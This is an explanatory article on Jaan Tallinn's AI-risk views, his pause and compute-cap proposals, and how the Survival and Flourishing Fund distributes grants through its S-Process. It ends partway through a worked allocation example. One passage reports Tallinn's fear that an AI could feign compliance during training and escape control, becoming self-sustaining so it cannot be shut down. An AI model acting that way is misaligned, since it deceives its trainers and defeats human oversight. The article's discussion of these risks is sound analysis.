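# Jaan Tallinn's warnings about AI and what the Survival and Flourishing Fund pays for

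## Who is Jaan Tallinn, and what is the Survival and Flourishing Fund?

Jaan Tallinn is an Estonian programmer and investor, born in 1972, who helped build the internet telephone service Skype and later became one of the largest private funders of work on the dangers of advanced AI. Much of his giving passes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which collects grant applications and organises their evaluation. Tallinn supplies most of the money, and panels of evaluators, whom SFF calls Recommenders, propose where it should go. The panels' membership changes from round to round.

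Tallinn warns that AI could end humanity, has backed a halt to the development of the most powerful systems, and favours limits on computing power. The Recommenders need not share any of these views, so the grants may not closely follow his concerns. SFF publishes enough figures to partly assess how closely they do.

### Tallinn's money and his concerns

In a *Fortune* profile, *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, Kahn (2020) describes Tallinn as a pioneer of peer-to-peer software, in which users' computers exchange data directly. He co-founded the file-sharing service Kazaa and then used similar technology at Skype. Kahn calls him both a co-founder of Skype and one of its first engineering hires. Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* (2026) calls him "one of the founding engineers", which is probably the safer label.

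Tallinn put his Skype money into European technology start-ups and was an early investor in DeepMind, the London AI company now owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Kahn also lists him among the early backers of OpenAI. In 2019, a business publication estimated his fortune at $900M. It could be much higher or lower now, given the time since then and because Tallinn told Kahn that he kept most of his personal wealth in cryptocurrency.

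According to Kahn, investing in DeepMind first made Tallinn worry that superhuman AI might destroy the human race. He later co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge University and the Future of Life Institute in Cambridge, Massachusetts. "Existential risk" means the risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which humanity could not recover. He also gave money to the Future of Humanity Institute, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's group at Oxford, and to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which works on making smarter-than-human AI safe. When a commenter asked why a European spends so much of his money in America, Tallinn (2025) answered that the options were better there, and that when he first took an interest in AI safety, almost everyone who knew anything about it lived in the San Francisco Bay Area, apart from a few in Oxford.

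People in this field use the term *threat model* for an account of which harm to fear, how it would come about and what could prevent it. Two donors who both worry about AI can have different threat models. One might expect a system to slip out of human control and kill everyone, while the other expects a government or a company to use perfectly obedient systems to make its own power permanent. They would probably fund different organisations, and some work that seems urgent to the first would seem irrelevant to the second.

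Two remedies matter especially for Tallinn. A *pause* is a halt to training AI systems beyond a stated level of capability or computing power, for a fixed time or until developers meet some condition. *Hardware governance* means limiting or checking AI development through the chips and data centres it depends on. For example, a government could cap the computing power that goes into a single system, certify large data centres, or require chips with a built-in mechanism that enforces a rule. A pause is hard to enforce unless somebody can tell who is still training. Hardware governance can help with this because inspectors can count large clusters of specialised chips more easily than they can find copies of a program.

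### Founder or Funder?

Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI researcher at UC Berkeley, founded the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), although Tallinn's name is closely associated with it. SFF's home page says Critch "established SFF with the support of Jaan Tallinn" and co-developed its method for choosing grants. SFF received its first money in 2019, about $2M from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that provides free services to university groups working on existential risk. Critch had also started BERI, in 2017 according to the EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* entry. *Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open* (2019), a forum post by someone helping to distribute the money, describes the new fund as taking over a large part of BERI's grantmaking.

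However, Tallinn's donations paid for BERI's grant programme, so he indirectly funded SFF's first $2M, though he did not set up SFF. The right word for him is "Funder", SFF's term for a donor whose money a round distributes.

SFF calls itself a "virtual fund" and mostly helps donors decide where to give without holding their money. It does have a donor-advised fund under its own name at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a public charity that legally owns the assets in the account and pays out grants on the adviser's suggestion. A separate company, Survival and Flourishing Corp, builds the evaluation software, runs the operations and processes some of the grants. SFF always speaks of "recommendations" because somebody else has to make the payment.

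Tallinn was the only Funder in 2025, but not in some earlier years. The grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists for the first half of 2020 total $1.82M, of which $0.92M came from Tallinn, $0.65M from SFF's own account and $0.25M from Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur. McCaleb still took part in the second half of 2021, though *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open* (2021) identifies Tallinn as the largest funder by then.

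For its 2026 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) invited applications with Tallinn as the Funder, but its list of the resulting grants names Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, alongside him for more than half of the recipients. If the two amounts listed for each shared grant follow the order of the names, Tallinn's share of the round is about $34M and Moskovitz's is about $29M. Only Tallinn's share is evidence about his concerns. Both figures are sums of the individual grants, and together they fall roughly $0.5M short of the total that SFF announced.

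### How his money reaches a grantee

Tallinn's donations travel by several routes, and his own say differs from one to the next.

- In an S-Process round (the name is short for "Simulation Process"), organisations apply, Recommenders put numbers on how much good each further dollar would do, and software turns those numbers into proposed grants over six to eight months.
- A Speculation Grant is a fast early grant, usually with money in the bank within a month of approval, which also guarantees that the Recommenders will consider the application in the next round.
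- The Initiative Committee, which SFF introduced in 2024, looks for projects itself and makes grants without waiting for applications.
- Lightspeed Grants was a separate programme that organised $9.62M of grants with Tallinn's money in 2023.
- Direct gifts go from Tallinn to the recipient with no panel in between.

Speculators, who are chosen by Tallinn or one of SFF's advisers, approve Speculation Grants. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson became one in January 2022. In *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!*, Aaronson (2022) explained that Tallinn was giving him $200,000 to pass on to charities however he saw fit, ideally with some connection to the survival of civilisation. These grants matter more than their size suggests because they are usually the way into SFF's other funding. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, over 95% of the applications that Recommenders evaluated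 in past rounds had received a Speculation Grant.

The Initiative Committee is a much smaller group. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee* page describes discussions among Tallinn, Critch, a second adviser named Eric Rogstad, and two to five anonymous voters who approve or reject each grant.

Kahn documents one of Tallinn's direct gifts in detail, to the London company Faculty AI, in which Tallinn already held shares. In January 2018 he sent it about $434,000 in the cryptocurrency ether (350 units), and in March 2020 he added about $316,000 in bitcoin (50 coins). He gave in cryptocurrency because selling it first would have triggered capital gains tax and left less to give. The money paid for work on bias, privacy and transparency in present-day AI systems. Tallinn reasoned that tools for understanding these systems might also make it safer to deploy AI smarter than people.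 This is only one gift, but it's a reason not to assume that the money he gives directly goes only to work that mentions extinction.

Survival and Flourishing Corp has also recently begun offering a prize of between $5M and $20M for getting rival AI laboratories to inspect one another's security before they deploy new systems. The Survival and Flourishing Fund reports that Tallinn has promised at least $5M of that, and up to $5M more if other funders contribute.

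### How much money

The table adds up the totals that SFF has announced for each round. The totals through 2024 come from the fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, except for the first round of 2019, whose total is the sum of the listed grants. The 2025 figure comes from the *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), and the 2026 figure comes from SFF's home page.

| Year | Rounds | Sum |
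| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | third quarter $0.88M, fourth quarter $2.01M | $2.9M |
| 2020 | first half $1.82M, second half $3.63M | $5.4M |
| 2021 | first half $9.76M, second half $9.61M | $19.4M |
| 2022 | first half $8.06M, second half $10M | $18.1M |
| 2023 | first half $21M, second half $21.29M (including Lightspeed Grants) | $42.3M |
| 2024 | general round $19.86M, round for AI chip safeguards $4.1M | $24.0M |
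| 2025 | one round with three panels | $34.9M |
| 2026 | Main Round only | $63.6M |

The 2026 entry leaves out three smaller Theme Rounds, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. SFF planned to spend $2M to $4M on each and expected to announce recommendations by the end of November 2026.

SFF has recently distributed far more than it forecast. It expected to distribute $10M to $20M in 2025 and $14M to $28M in the 2026 Main Round, and exceeded both ranges. Moskovitz's arrival accounts for most of the excess in the 2026 round, though Tallinn's $34M alone would have exceeded the upper estimate.

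Tallinn's personal accounts follow a different logic. In 2020 he published a commitment covering the years 2020 to 2024, which he announced in a short post, *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* (2020). He tied the amount to the price of ether. For 2024, as Tallinn (2025), in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*, set out, the sum was 20,000 times the lowest price that ether reached during the year:

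20,000 × $2,100 = $42M

If ether had fallen to $1,000 at any point in 2024, the commitment would have dropped to $20M. This design is sensible for someone who holds most of his wealth in cryptocurrency, because the obligation rises and falls roughly with his means. Using the year's lowest price also means that, if the price crashes, he doesn't owe an amount based on an earlier brief peak.

Tallinn comfortably exceeded his commitment. He completed the pledge in 2024, when his donations funded $51M of what he calls endpoint grants, excluding another $2.0M for administration and software development. He has kept giving without making a new pledge. When a commenter asked whether he had an endgame for his fortune, given how soon powerful AI might arrive, he replied that he had no plan because his expectations about timing were too uncertain.

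Tallinn's giving for 2025 is only partly known, because the yearly overviews linked from his pledge post end with 2024. He made over $4M of endpoint grants in the first quarter, and by April he had promised at least $10M to that year's SFF round, which eventually recommended more than three times that amount. Adding the first-quarter grants to the round's total would not give a reliable figure for the year. The $4M may well include Speculation Grants that SFF later counted as part of the round, and some of the round's money depends on conditions that grantees might not meet.

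### Why the totals don't match

In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $34.33M in grants but expected grantees to receive $34.92M. The extra $0.59M came from Speculation Grants that were larger than the amounts the Recommenders later proposed for the same organisations, and SFF didn't ask for the difference back. Of the recommended money, $9.71M (28%) took the form of Matching Pledges, which a grantee receives only if it raises outside donations, so some of it could in principle go unpaid. Tallinn described the pledges as an experiment to get applicants to raise money more widely, because SFF's funds were "getting ridiculously contested".

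All of this also applies to SFF's yearly sums, which have some complications of their own. They include other donors' money whenever Tallinn was not the only Funder. The 2023 sum is high partly because Tallinn asked SFF to include the Lightspeed money in its announcement, and without that money it is $32.7M. Grants are also sometimes paid in a later year than their round. SFF planned to pay out the 2026 Theme Rounds as late as March 2027, and Tallinn mentions 2024 grants that were still unpaid in 2025.

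Tallinn's personal total counts only his own money, but it covers every route, including the Initiative Committee and direct gifts. In 2024 he reported $51M, about $27M more than the $24.0M from SFF's two rounds that year. Some of that difference was surely money he gave outside the S-Process, but the amount he gave that way could be lower or higher than $27M. It would be lower if the $51M includes late payments from the big second round of 2023, and higher if part of the 2024 rounds was paid in 2025.

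## What does Tallinn say about extinction, a pause and AI hardware?

Tallinn's claims about extinction, a pause and computing power need different arguments. Someone could accept that extinction is a real possibility but think a pause would let less careful companies take the lead. Someone else could favour a pause but doubt that governments can enforce one by counting chips. The distinction also matters for interpreting SFF's grants, since a grant can address extinction without involving a pause or hardware.

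Tallinn was worried about AI before he invested in it. He says he came across the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2007 or 2008, while he was still at Skype, although Kahn traces his worry to DeepMind, which started in 2010. In March 2009 he and Yudkowsky talked for four hours in a restaurant at San Francisco airport, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023). Tallinn came as a sceptic and looked for holes in the argument, but found none.

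### How could AI kill everyone?

Tallinn's argument starts with the observation that humans, not chimpanzees, decide what happens on Earth, because humans are more capable. He explained it to the podcast host Nathan Labenz in April 2023, in Cognitive Revolution's *Pausing the AI Revolution?*. He expects AI to surpass human ability, and humans would then lose the advantage that put them in charge. This would not require the AI to be conscious or to hate anyone. Tallinn thinks it will probably just be very competent. He considers it an illusion that clever enough machines will turn into people like us, whom we should then welcome into society.

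Tallinn thinks developers can't choose the motives of the machines they build, which makes capable machines more of a problem. Training selects a system for its behaviour, and many different sets of motives can produce the same behaviour. He is most afraid that a system will work out that it is in training and act as its trainers wish until it can escape. He compares training with evolution, which selected our ancestors for reproduction but produced creatures that mostly pursue other things once their surroundings change. He calls the current method "summon and tame", because a company spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run, looks at what came out and then tries to correct it. That works on weak systems. He also thinks the trend is bad, since people could at least read the hand-written rules of the 1980s, whereas nobody can read the motives of a model that has taught itself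 from a huge amount of text.

Finally, anyone who delegates a task gives up some control over the result, and AI research is the task Tallinn least wants people to delegate to AI. Once AI systems can develop new AI systems better than any human researcher can, they will create the most capable minds on the planet without human help and perhaps without human permission.

By 2026 he had made this last step central to his case, calling it "self-sustaining AI". In late April 2026 he told the physicist Steve Hsu on the podcast Manifold that the term means an AI that can build its own infrastructure and improve itself without human help. He also uses the idea to answer the suggestion that we could simply pull the plug. He argues that people can do that today only because AI can't yet keep its own machines running, and he points to COVID, which is still around even though governments tried to stop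 it.

Tallinn described one way AI could cause human extinction without any machine attacking people out of malice. A company automates more and more of its jobs, eventually including the chief executive's, and carries on developing AI with no people left in it. The rest of the economy automates too. Robots build the data centres and other robots guard them, so human police and armies can no longer enforce the law there. Data centres then outcompete farms for land, and people starve because the economy has stopped producing for them.

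Tallinn told Hsu that this scenario was "probably not very likely", because it has too many steps and each added detail lowers its probability. He can also imagine a shortcut in which AI becomes self-sustaining entirely outside the economy, as a virus does. He has some hope that before anyone builds an unstoppable system, somebody may build one that is only barely able to sustain itself or do massive damage, and that system may try. If it failed, the attempt would presumably serve as a warning.

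The weakest part of the story is probably the move from "machines do most of the work" to "nobody can stop them", since governments would have to stand by for a long time while it happened. Tallinn more or less concedes this when he says economic pressure will push people out unless they act against it. He points to human cloning, which could have been profitable but which people mostly declined to do, and to the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. So his threat model depends heavily on whether companies and governments can hold back.

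### Why competition makes it likelier

Tallinn says AI companies mostly can't hold back. A laboratory with something impressive must publish it quickly to attract revenue and investment, and it has every reason to use its current AI to build the next one faster. If one company slows down alone, it drops out of the race, which continues without it. He told Manifold that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, once planned to build a comfortable lead, stop at some point and use the lead to make AI safe. The plan failed when OpenAI appeared, followed by Anthropic and xAI, because talented people and ideas move between companies and nobody gets far enough ahead.

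This explains why Tallinn puts little weight on which laboratory is the most careful. He said in 2023 that Anthropic, in which he holds shares, had much more of a safety culture than DeepMind or OpenAI, but in the same answer he called such differences "second order effects" compared with the risk that all of them were taking with everyone's lives. In a 2026 conversation, he guessed that the world spends about $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure and less than $1 billion on safety, though he added that the safety figure depends on what counts as safety spending.

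Tallinn pictures the world as a game with four players. The AI companies have hardly any free will. The US government is the most powerful player but has a conflict of interest, because so much of its economic advantage comes from those companies. The Chinese government makes reasonable-sounding statements, but he says he can't tell what lies behind them. Everybody else is "asleep at the wheel", though this group includes most of the world's people and resources. If he is right about the companies, only governments can stop the race, and he addresses most of his proposals to them.

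### How soon, and how sure is he?

On timing, Tallinn would commit only to "years, not decades" in April 2026. He said he wasn't 90% sure of any particular date and mostly deferred to people who study the question, especially the team behind *AI 2027*, a forecast of rapid AI progress that he had supported.

He was more specific about the danger in 2023. He put the chance of a disaster that ends all life at between 1% and 50% for each tenfold increase in the computing power behind the largest training runs. To get a single figure he took the geometric mean:

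√(0.01 × 0.50) ≈ 0.07

He thought that developers could manage perhaps five or six more such increases, and that by then "we are more likely dead than not". The arithmetic doesn't quite get there. At 7% per step, the total risk is

after five steps: 1 − 0.93⁵ ≈ 30%
after six steps: 1 − 0.93⁶ ≈ 35%

and it takes ten steps to pass 50%. For his conclusion to hold after five or six, each would have to carry a risk of roughly 11% to 13%. That is well inside his range, and he might reasonably say that later steps are more dangerous than earlier ones, so the conclusion isn't a wild one. But the range is doing nearly all the work. Six steps at 1% give a total risk of about 6%, and six steps at 50% give 98%.

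He also said that one step took 6 to 18 months at the time, which would put the end of the series between late 2025 and 2032. Labenz asked whether humanity had just survived a 7% risk with GPT-4, the OpenAI model that had come out a month earlier. Tallinn admitted that hindsight made him want to say no, but he thought an estimate below 1% would have been unreasonable given what he knew beforehand. Survival so far is some evidence against the top of his range but little evidence against the bottom, since a 1% risk usually passes without incident.

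In 2026 he declined to give an overall probability, saying that he did not want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy or sabotage his own efforts by fixing a number that he might still lower. He said instead that if he gave up work on AI risk completely and spent his time dancing, "we are probably like 80, 80% doomed or something". That figure describes a world without his efforts, so it should not be reported as his forecast. Taken literally, it would imply either that he thinks his own work makes a noticeable difference to the odds or that the real figure is also close to 80%. It also can't be compared with the 2023 range, which was a risk per step. In both interviews, he suggested that the default outcome is bad and that people can change it. In 2023 he compared humanity to a cancer patient with a poor prognosis, whose life after a cure could be unimaginably good.

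In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the best-known public version of the extinction claim. It is a single sentence that puts the risk of extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war and calls reducing it "a global priority". The heads of major AI companies signed it. They risked little by signing, because the sentence did not commit them to a pause or any other limit. Tallinn was on the Center's board by the end of that year, according to a conference biography, SCAI's *Jaan TALLINN* (2023). SFF quotes the sentence in its 2026 call for work on human self-enhancement.

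### The pause letter and what followed

Two months earlier, Tallinn had sought a pause in AI training that would have cost the companies a good deal. On 21 March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, he and his colleagues at the Future of Life Institute held a call. They noted that many people, including some inside the laboratories, were worried but might not know how many others felt the same. The institute, which had written open letters before, quickly drafted another to make these people aware of one another. It asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, and asked governments to impose a pause if the laboratories would not agree to one. Work on smaller models and most other research could continue. Tallinn said the groups that mattered for the moment were OpenAI, Google with DeepMind, and Anthropic.

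The six-month limit was in some drafts and not in others. Tallinn did not think six months would make the next generation of models safe. He hoped for progress on understanding how existing models work inside, for tests during training that would give some guarantee about what was emerging, and for society to get used to living with machines that can pass for people. The deciding argument was that companies that refused an indefinite pause could say they would have accepted a short one, but could not say so after refusing six months. Looking back in 2026, he similarly said the deadline was meant to make it plain that no pause was feasible without government intervention.

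On that reading, the letter's failure to stop any leading laboratory was partly a success. Tens of thousands of people signed it in the first few days, while the institute's earlier letters had drawn about a thousand signatures or fewer. Tallinn told Semafor that he was disappointed that the companies he had funded did not sign. Anthropic replied that its policy is not to sign petitions. Tallinn had invested partly to displace "money that doesn't care" and to have some influence from inside, and he now said that "Plan A failed". He complained that companies were worried in private but publicly avoided any step that would address the worry. A couple of weeks earlier, he had told Cognitive Revolution that laboratories were happy to talk about slowing down at some point but never said when.

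In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute issued a second statement, on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Tallinn summarised it on Manifold as a demand for wide support from society and scientists before anyone rushes to build a system that we would probably lose control of. The institute's 2023 letter set a period after which training could resume, but the 2025 statement sets no date and makes development depend on that support. It also concerns systems that do not exist yet, whereas the 2023 letter would have stopped work that companies were about to start. Tallinn calls both texts "ours", meaning the institute's, and does not mention whether he personally signed the second.

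Tallinn welcomed the calls for restraint in early 2026, though in fairly general terms. Hassabis and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had both supported some kind of slowdown at Davos in January, and Tallinn said that people should listen when the heads of AI companies ask for one. He also praised Anthropic for delaying the release of its model Mythos, which he called the first serious counterexample to his view that companies will not regulate themselves. He said he had no direct part in the decision, and hoped that one company's restraint would take some of the pressure off the others. He made these comments in April, so they don't cover any later proposals.

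Tallinn was more guarded about why company leaders acknowledge the risk of extinction. A leader may believe in it, or may acknowledge it because clever employees who believe in it would not respect a boss who didn't. He was "pretty sure" that many of the leaders are sincere. When an interviewer asked about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's push for an international treaty, he neither endorsed nor rejected its plan. He said too few people understood how much trouble everyone was in, and a treaty would be easier to get if more did. He rejected the common objection that China would never go along, arguing that the Chinese say they are open to coordination and nobody should dismiss this without trying.

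His strategy has changed more. When he began, he supported a few small groups and tried to make the subject respectable in universities. Later he talked to legislators, directly or through the Future of Life Institute, and he admits that this "hasn't gone far with this US administration". He now wants to build popular demand for rules, so that politicians have a reason to act. He observed that people in the West tell pollsters AI is bad, but don't mention AI when asked what is bad. He thinks public demonstrations of what current systems can do would help. He therefore considers OpenClaw, a widely discussed AI agent, good on balance for now, because most of the risks would exist without it and people would not see them.

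Tallinn says people who fear extinction should not campaign on lost jobs instead, even though voters already care about jobs. He thinks people should say what they are actually worried about, while admitting that the other problems are real and need attention too. He is "fairly convinced" that solving these neighbouring problems would not by itself save us. If a large part of his money turned out to go to them, that would depart from his stated view and could not be explained as a tactic for preventing extinction.

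### Capping computing power

Tallinn made his clearest call for a limit on hardware in an April 2023 interview with Semafor. He said the best thing governments could do to limit AI was to cap the computing power that developers may use to train new models. Such a cap has no end date, unlike a six-month pause. It also gives inspectors something to measure before anyone knows what a model can do, which a ban on "dangerous" models does not.

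Tallinn supports his case for a cap by comparing AI with nuclear weapons. Enriching uranium takes enormous amounts of energy and is hard to hide, but enriched material is much harder to track. Training a large model is like the enrichment stage. It happens in a few places, costs a fortune and uses so much electricity that Tallinn half-joked aliens could see it from space. Control becomes much harder after training, because a finished model can be stolen and costs far less to run than to train, so whoever has trained one can run many copies. A cap therefore has to work before training ends. Tallinn told Cognitive Revolution that people inside the laboratories found this reasoning sensible, and that American export controls on chips for China had already made the problem easier, though it was still far from solved.

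Semafor's reporter objected in the same article that building something lethal might soon take no more than a laptop, and that no regulation could prevent that. Tallinn accepts much of this. He likes to cite Yudkowsky's "Moore's law of mad science", according to which the IQ needed to destroy the world drops by a point or two every couple of years, and he guessed in 2023 that about a dozen organisations would be able to attempt a successor to GPT-4 within two years. But frontier models are much easier to train in one large data centre than on scattered machines, so without a pause he expects a big laboratory to destroy the world before anybody with a laptop can. If a pause does happen, he thinks the main worry becomes stolen models and cheap hardware. This seems right, but it means that a cap would only delay the danger and would have to get stricter as chips and methods improve.

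In 2026, Tallinn still seemed to think that less hardware was safer. He told Manifold that the war in Iran had probably delayed data centres planned for the Middle East, and he considered the delay good news for AI safety.

### The priorities he gives to applicants

Tallinn also writes down his philanthropic priorities, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund presented to applicants in its call for the 2025 round. An earlier version, which a critic attacked in a forum discussion of his AI investments, contained six proposals for restricting AI. The proposals' names leave some room for interpretation, so the descriptions below explain how rules of these kinds generally work and, for two of them, include the Future of Life Institute's own designs. Tallinn's versions may differ in some details.

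- Liability law would make developers pay for the harm they cause. Normally a victim has to prove that the company was careless. Under strict liability, which the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes for catastrophes caused by frontier developers, the victim does not. This would counter the race by putting a price on recklessness. It can only work through disasters that leave courts standing, so it deters extinction indirectly at best.
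- Labelling would oblige companies to tell people when they are dealing with a machine or with something a machine made. This is a remedy for deception, and of the six it has the least to do with a system that escapes control.
- A veto committee would be a group outside the company with the power to block a planned training run. It would answer Tallinn's worry about concentrated power. He likes a friend's remark that the people who will decide the future of the world would fit in an elevator.
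- Data-centre certification would require operators of large computing clusters to meet conditions on security and monitoring before they switch them on. It is aimed at secret training and at the theft of finished models, and inspectors would need something like it to enforce a cap.
- Speed limits could restrict how much computing power goes into one system, as in his 2023 proposal, or how fast a data centre may run it. Either would slow the loop in which AI improves AI. A limit on running speed would also preserve what Tallinn sees as a lucky and temporary feature of today's language models, that they think rather slowly.
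- A global off-switch would let people halt dangerous systems everywhere. The Future of Life Institute has asked the US government for a national version, in which developers build in a shutdown mechanism and test it regularly, and only a human can turn the system back on. The most capable systems would get a dead-man's switch, which normally means that the system stops unless somebody keeps confirming that it may run. This is the most direct answer to self-sustaining AI, and it has to be in place before such an AI exists.

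Half of the list depends on controlling chips and data centres, which fits Tallinn's view that hardware is the easiest part of AI to govern. Liability and labelling are ordinary consumer protection, and people who have never thought about extinction could support them.

### Are the priorities too soft?

The critic thought that these priorities would put "little to no actual pressure" on companies to stop reckless development. In the critic's view, the proposals were too complicated and too full of loopholes, and most had neither broad public support nor an established means of enforcement. The critic had liked the liability proposal, but thought that industry lobbying had since made such laws harder to pass. Labelling, the critic thought, was easy, worth doing and would hardly bother anyone. The critic objected most to veto committees, listing supposedly independent boards and institutes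 at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic and in the British and American governments, and arguing that interested parties had influenced, restructured or ignored them all. The critic thought that a citizens' assembly would at least leave some organised public support behind if a company ignored its decision.

The critic thought the three hardware proposals were technically neat but politically empty, because companies could go along with years of complicated proceedings and then undermine them once they were no longer useful. The critic suggested instead funding coalitions of residents, environmental groups and artists who try to block the construction of large data centres near them, or the tax exemptions that pay for these centres.

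The critic has a good point about power, because each of the six proposals assumes a government willing to pass and enforce it, and Tallinn himself said in 2026 that work on legislators had not got far in Washington. But blocking a data centre in one town may just move it to another town or country, while certification and compute caps could in principle apply wherever the chips are. The two approaches are also less opposed than the critic suggests, since local campaigns might create the popular demand that Tallinn now says politicians need before they will act on anything more technical.

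Tallinn didn't defend the list. He replied that the page was more than a year old and "in bad need of an update", thanked the critic, and said he had forwarded the comments to the people drafting a new version. He agreed that the page was out of date, but not necessarily that it was too soft, and he didn't say which proposals he would drop or toughen. The Survival and Flourishing Fund again gave applicants guidance from him in its call for the 2026 round. But his reply shows only that a revision was under way, so it is safest to treat the six proposals as what he wanted at the time of that exchange. He may not stand by all of them today.

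## How does the S-Process turn opinions into grants?

Tallinn's written priorities are only guidance for the Recommenders, and the grant calculation doesn't enforce them. A grant depends on how highly the Recommenders value it, how much money each of them can direct, and the rule that combines the two.

According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*, Critch, Tallinn and Oliver Habryka of the forum LessWrong developed the method. Its name refers to "simulation" because the software simulates delegation, calculating which grants would result if the Funder let different people spend given amounts. Participants can see the provisional result during the round and change their minds. The software is still changing, and Habryka discussed his plans for a better platform with Chen in *podcast austin and oli on funding and incubating projects*.

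### Getting into the round

An organisation can apply at any time of year, and its application also serves as a request for a Speculation Grant. Speculators have until two weeks after the round's deadline to approve one. For the 2026 Main Round, the deadline was April 22 and the last day for approvals was May 6.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes under his first name, was a Recommender in 2021 and 2024. The threshold in 2024 was $10,000 in Speculation Grants, according to his post *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* (Zvi, 2024). Recommenders can also add an application that no Speculator approved, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund says this is rare.

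SFF expects Speculators to weigh its mission, Tallinn's priorities and their own judgement. They also have a financial reason to guess what the Recommenders will like, because SFF refills their budgets according to how highly the Recommenders later value their grants. If the Recommenders think a grant was very good, the Speculator's budget can get back more than the grant cost. Speculators have to guess without knowing who the Recommenders will be.

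Recommenders must at least skim every application that has a Speculation Grant. In 2024 there were well over 100 of these, and roughly $1M depended on each Recommender's decisions. Zvi read most of them once, looked at some of the linked documents and moved on. Even the applicants he investigated further mostly got only a phone call of 30 to 60 minutes. Recommenders declare conflicts of interest at the start, and their colleagues vote on whether they must stay out of a decision.

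### From an opinion to a curve

For each applicant, a Recommender draws a marginal value function, a curve showing the value of the next dollar at every level of funding. The curve for a small group that badly needs one salary might start very high and drop to almost nothing after $100,000, while the curve for a large institute might start lower and fall slowly over several million. The software doesn't let a curve rise, so a Recommender can't express the opinion that $50,000 is useless but $200,000 would be transformative.

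The units are arbitrary because, when a Recommender spends a budget, the software compares that person's numbers only with one another. Multiplying them all by ten changes nothing, so Recommenders don't have to agree on what a "7" means.

A curve also depends on more than how good an organisation is. In 2024, Zvi valued large contributions less if he thought the applicant could raise the money elsewhere. He thought that METR, which tests the abilities of frontier AI models, did great work, but that everyone knew this and its budget was outgrowing SFF. He still put a high value on giving it a small amount to show support.

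It's less clear whose values the curves should express. In 2024, Zvi described the task as judging charities by Tallinn's charitable goals. He was more torn in his account of the 2021 round. The Funders wanted Recommenders to use their own judgement and picture of the world, but also to serve the Funders' aims, and he had to decide how far to do each. Recommenders who resolve this differently can draw quite different curves from the same instructions and facts.

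Recommenders keep revising their first curves until the end of their panel's last meeting, when the numbers become final. In 2024 each panel met three or four times, for three hours each time. The software helps the members find their largest disagreements, and they choose topics by approval voting, in which everyone can vote for as many topics as they like.

### The allocation rule

The Funder also draws curves, but for Recommenders instead of charities. Each curve shows how much the Funder values letting a Recommender direct another dollar. These curves determine how much each Recommender can spend. In 2021, the largest amount a Recommender directed was about twice the smallest, not counting money Recommenders returned to the Funders.

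The software then spends these budgets. In its announcement for the second half of 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund describes an algorithm that takes turns distributing money from each Recommender in succession, using that person's curves to set priorities. Zvi adds that each turn moves $1,000 and takes into account where money has already gone. Together, these descriptions give the following rule:

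Recommender *i* gives the next $1,000 to the applicant *j* with the highest *vᵢⱼ*(*xⱼ*)

Here *vᵢⱼ* is the curve that Recommender *i* drew for applicant *j*, and *xⱼ* is how much the applicant has received from anyone so far in the simulation. Each turn adds $1,000 to *xⱼ* and subtracts it from the Recommender's remaining budget. The Recommenders keep taking turns until the budgets run out. In 2021 the list also contained an imaginary applicant called "hold", so a Recommender who saw nothing better could leave money with the Funders for later rounds.

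An applicant receives the amount the S-Process recommends minus any Speculation Grant it already had. If the Speculation Grant was larger, the applicant keeps the excess. In 2025, for example, the S-Process recommended $289,000 for the Center for AI Safety, which already had a Speculation Grant of about $434,000.

Readers can follow the logic from this, but they can't reproduce a round, because SFF's announcements don't give the Funder's curves, the order of turns or any individual Recommender's budget. SFF breaks its 2025 results down by panel, so outsiders can't tell which panel member directed which money unless Recommenders publish their own inputs. Tallinn could also make final adjustments that year, and the published figures don't separate these from the simulation's output.

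### An example with two evaluators

Suppose there are three applicants: a pause campaign, a project on chip verification (checking what AI chips are doing) and a project on fairness. Evaluator A cares most about the pause campaign but also likes chip verification. Evaluator B cares most about fairness and likes chip verification somewhat. The table shows how much each evaluator values giving each applicant another $100,000. The second row applies once an applicant already has $100,000.

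| Next $100,000 | Pause: A | Pause: B | Chips: A | Chips: B | Fairness: A | Fairness: B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 10 | 0 | 8.5 | 4 | 0 | 9 |
| Second | 9 | 0 | 6.5 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| Third | 8 | 0 | 4.5 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Fourth | 7 | 0 | 2.5 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Fifth | 6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Each evaluator in this example has $500,000 to give in steps of $100,000. A's five best steps are worth 10, 9, 8.5, 8 and 7, so A gives $400,000 to the pause campaign and $100,000 to chip verification. B's five best steps are worth 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5, and all of them are on fairness. B thinks chip verification is worth funding but gives it nothing, because the first step on chips is worth 4, less than the fifth step on fairness.

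Now let the whole $1M follow the average of the two sets of values. The first step on chip verification is worth (8.5 + 4)/2 = 6.25, more than any other step on the list. The first step on the pause campaign is worth only 5, because B's zero pulls it down, and the first step on fairness is worth 4.5. The ten best steps, in order, are

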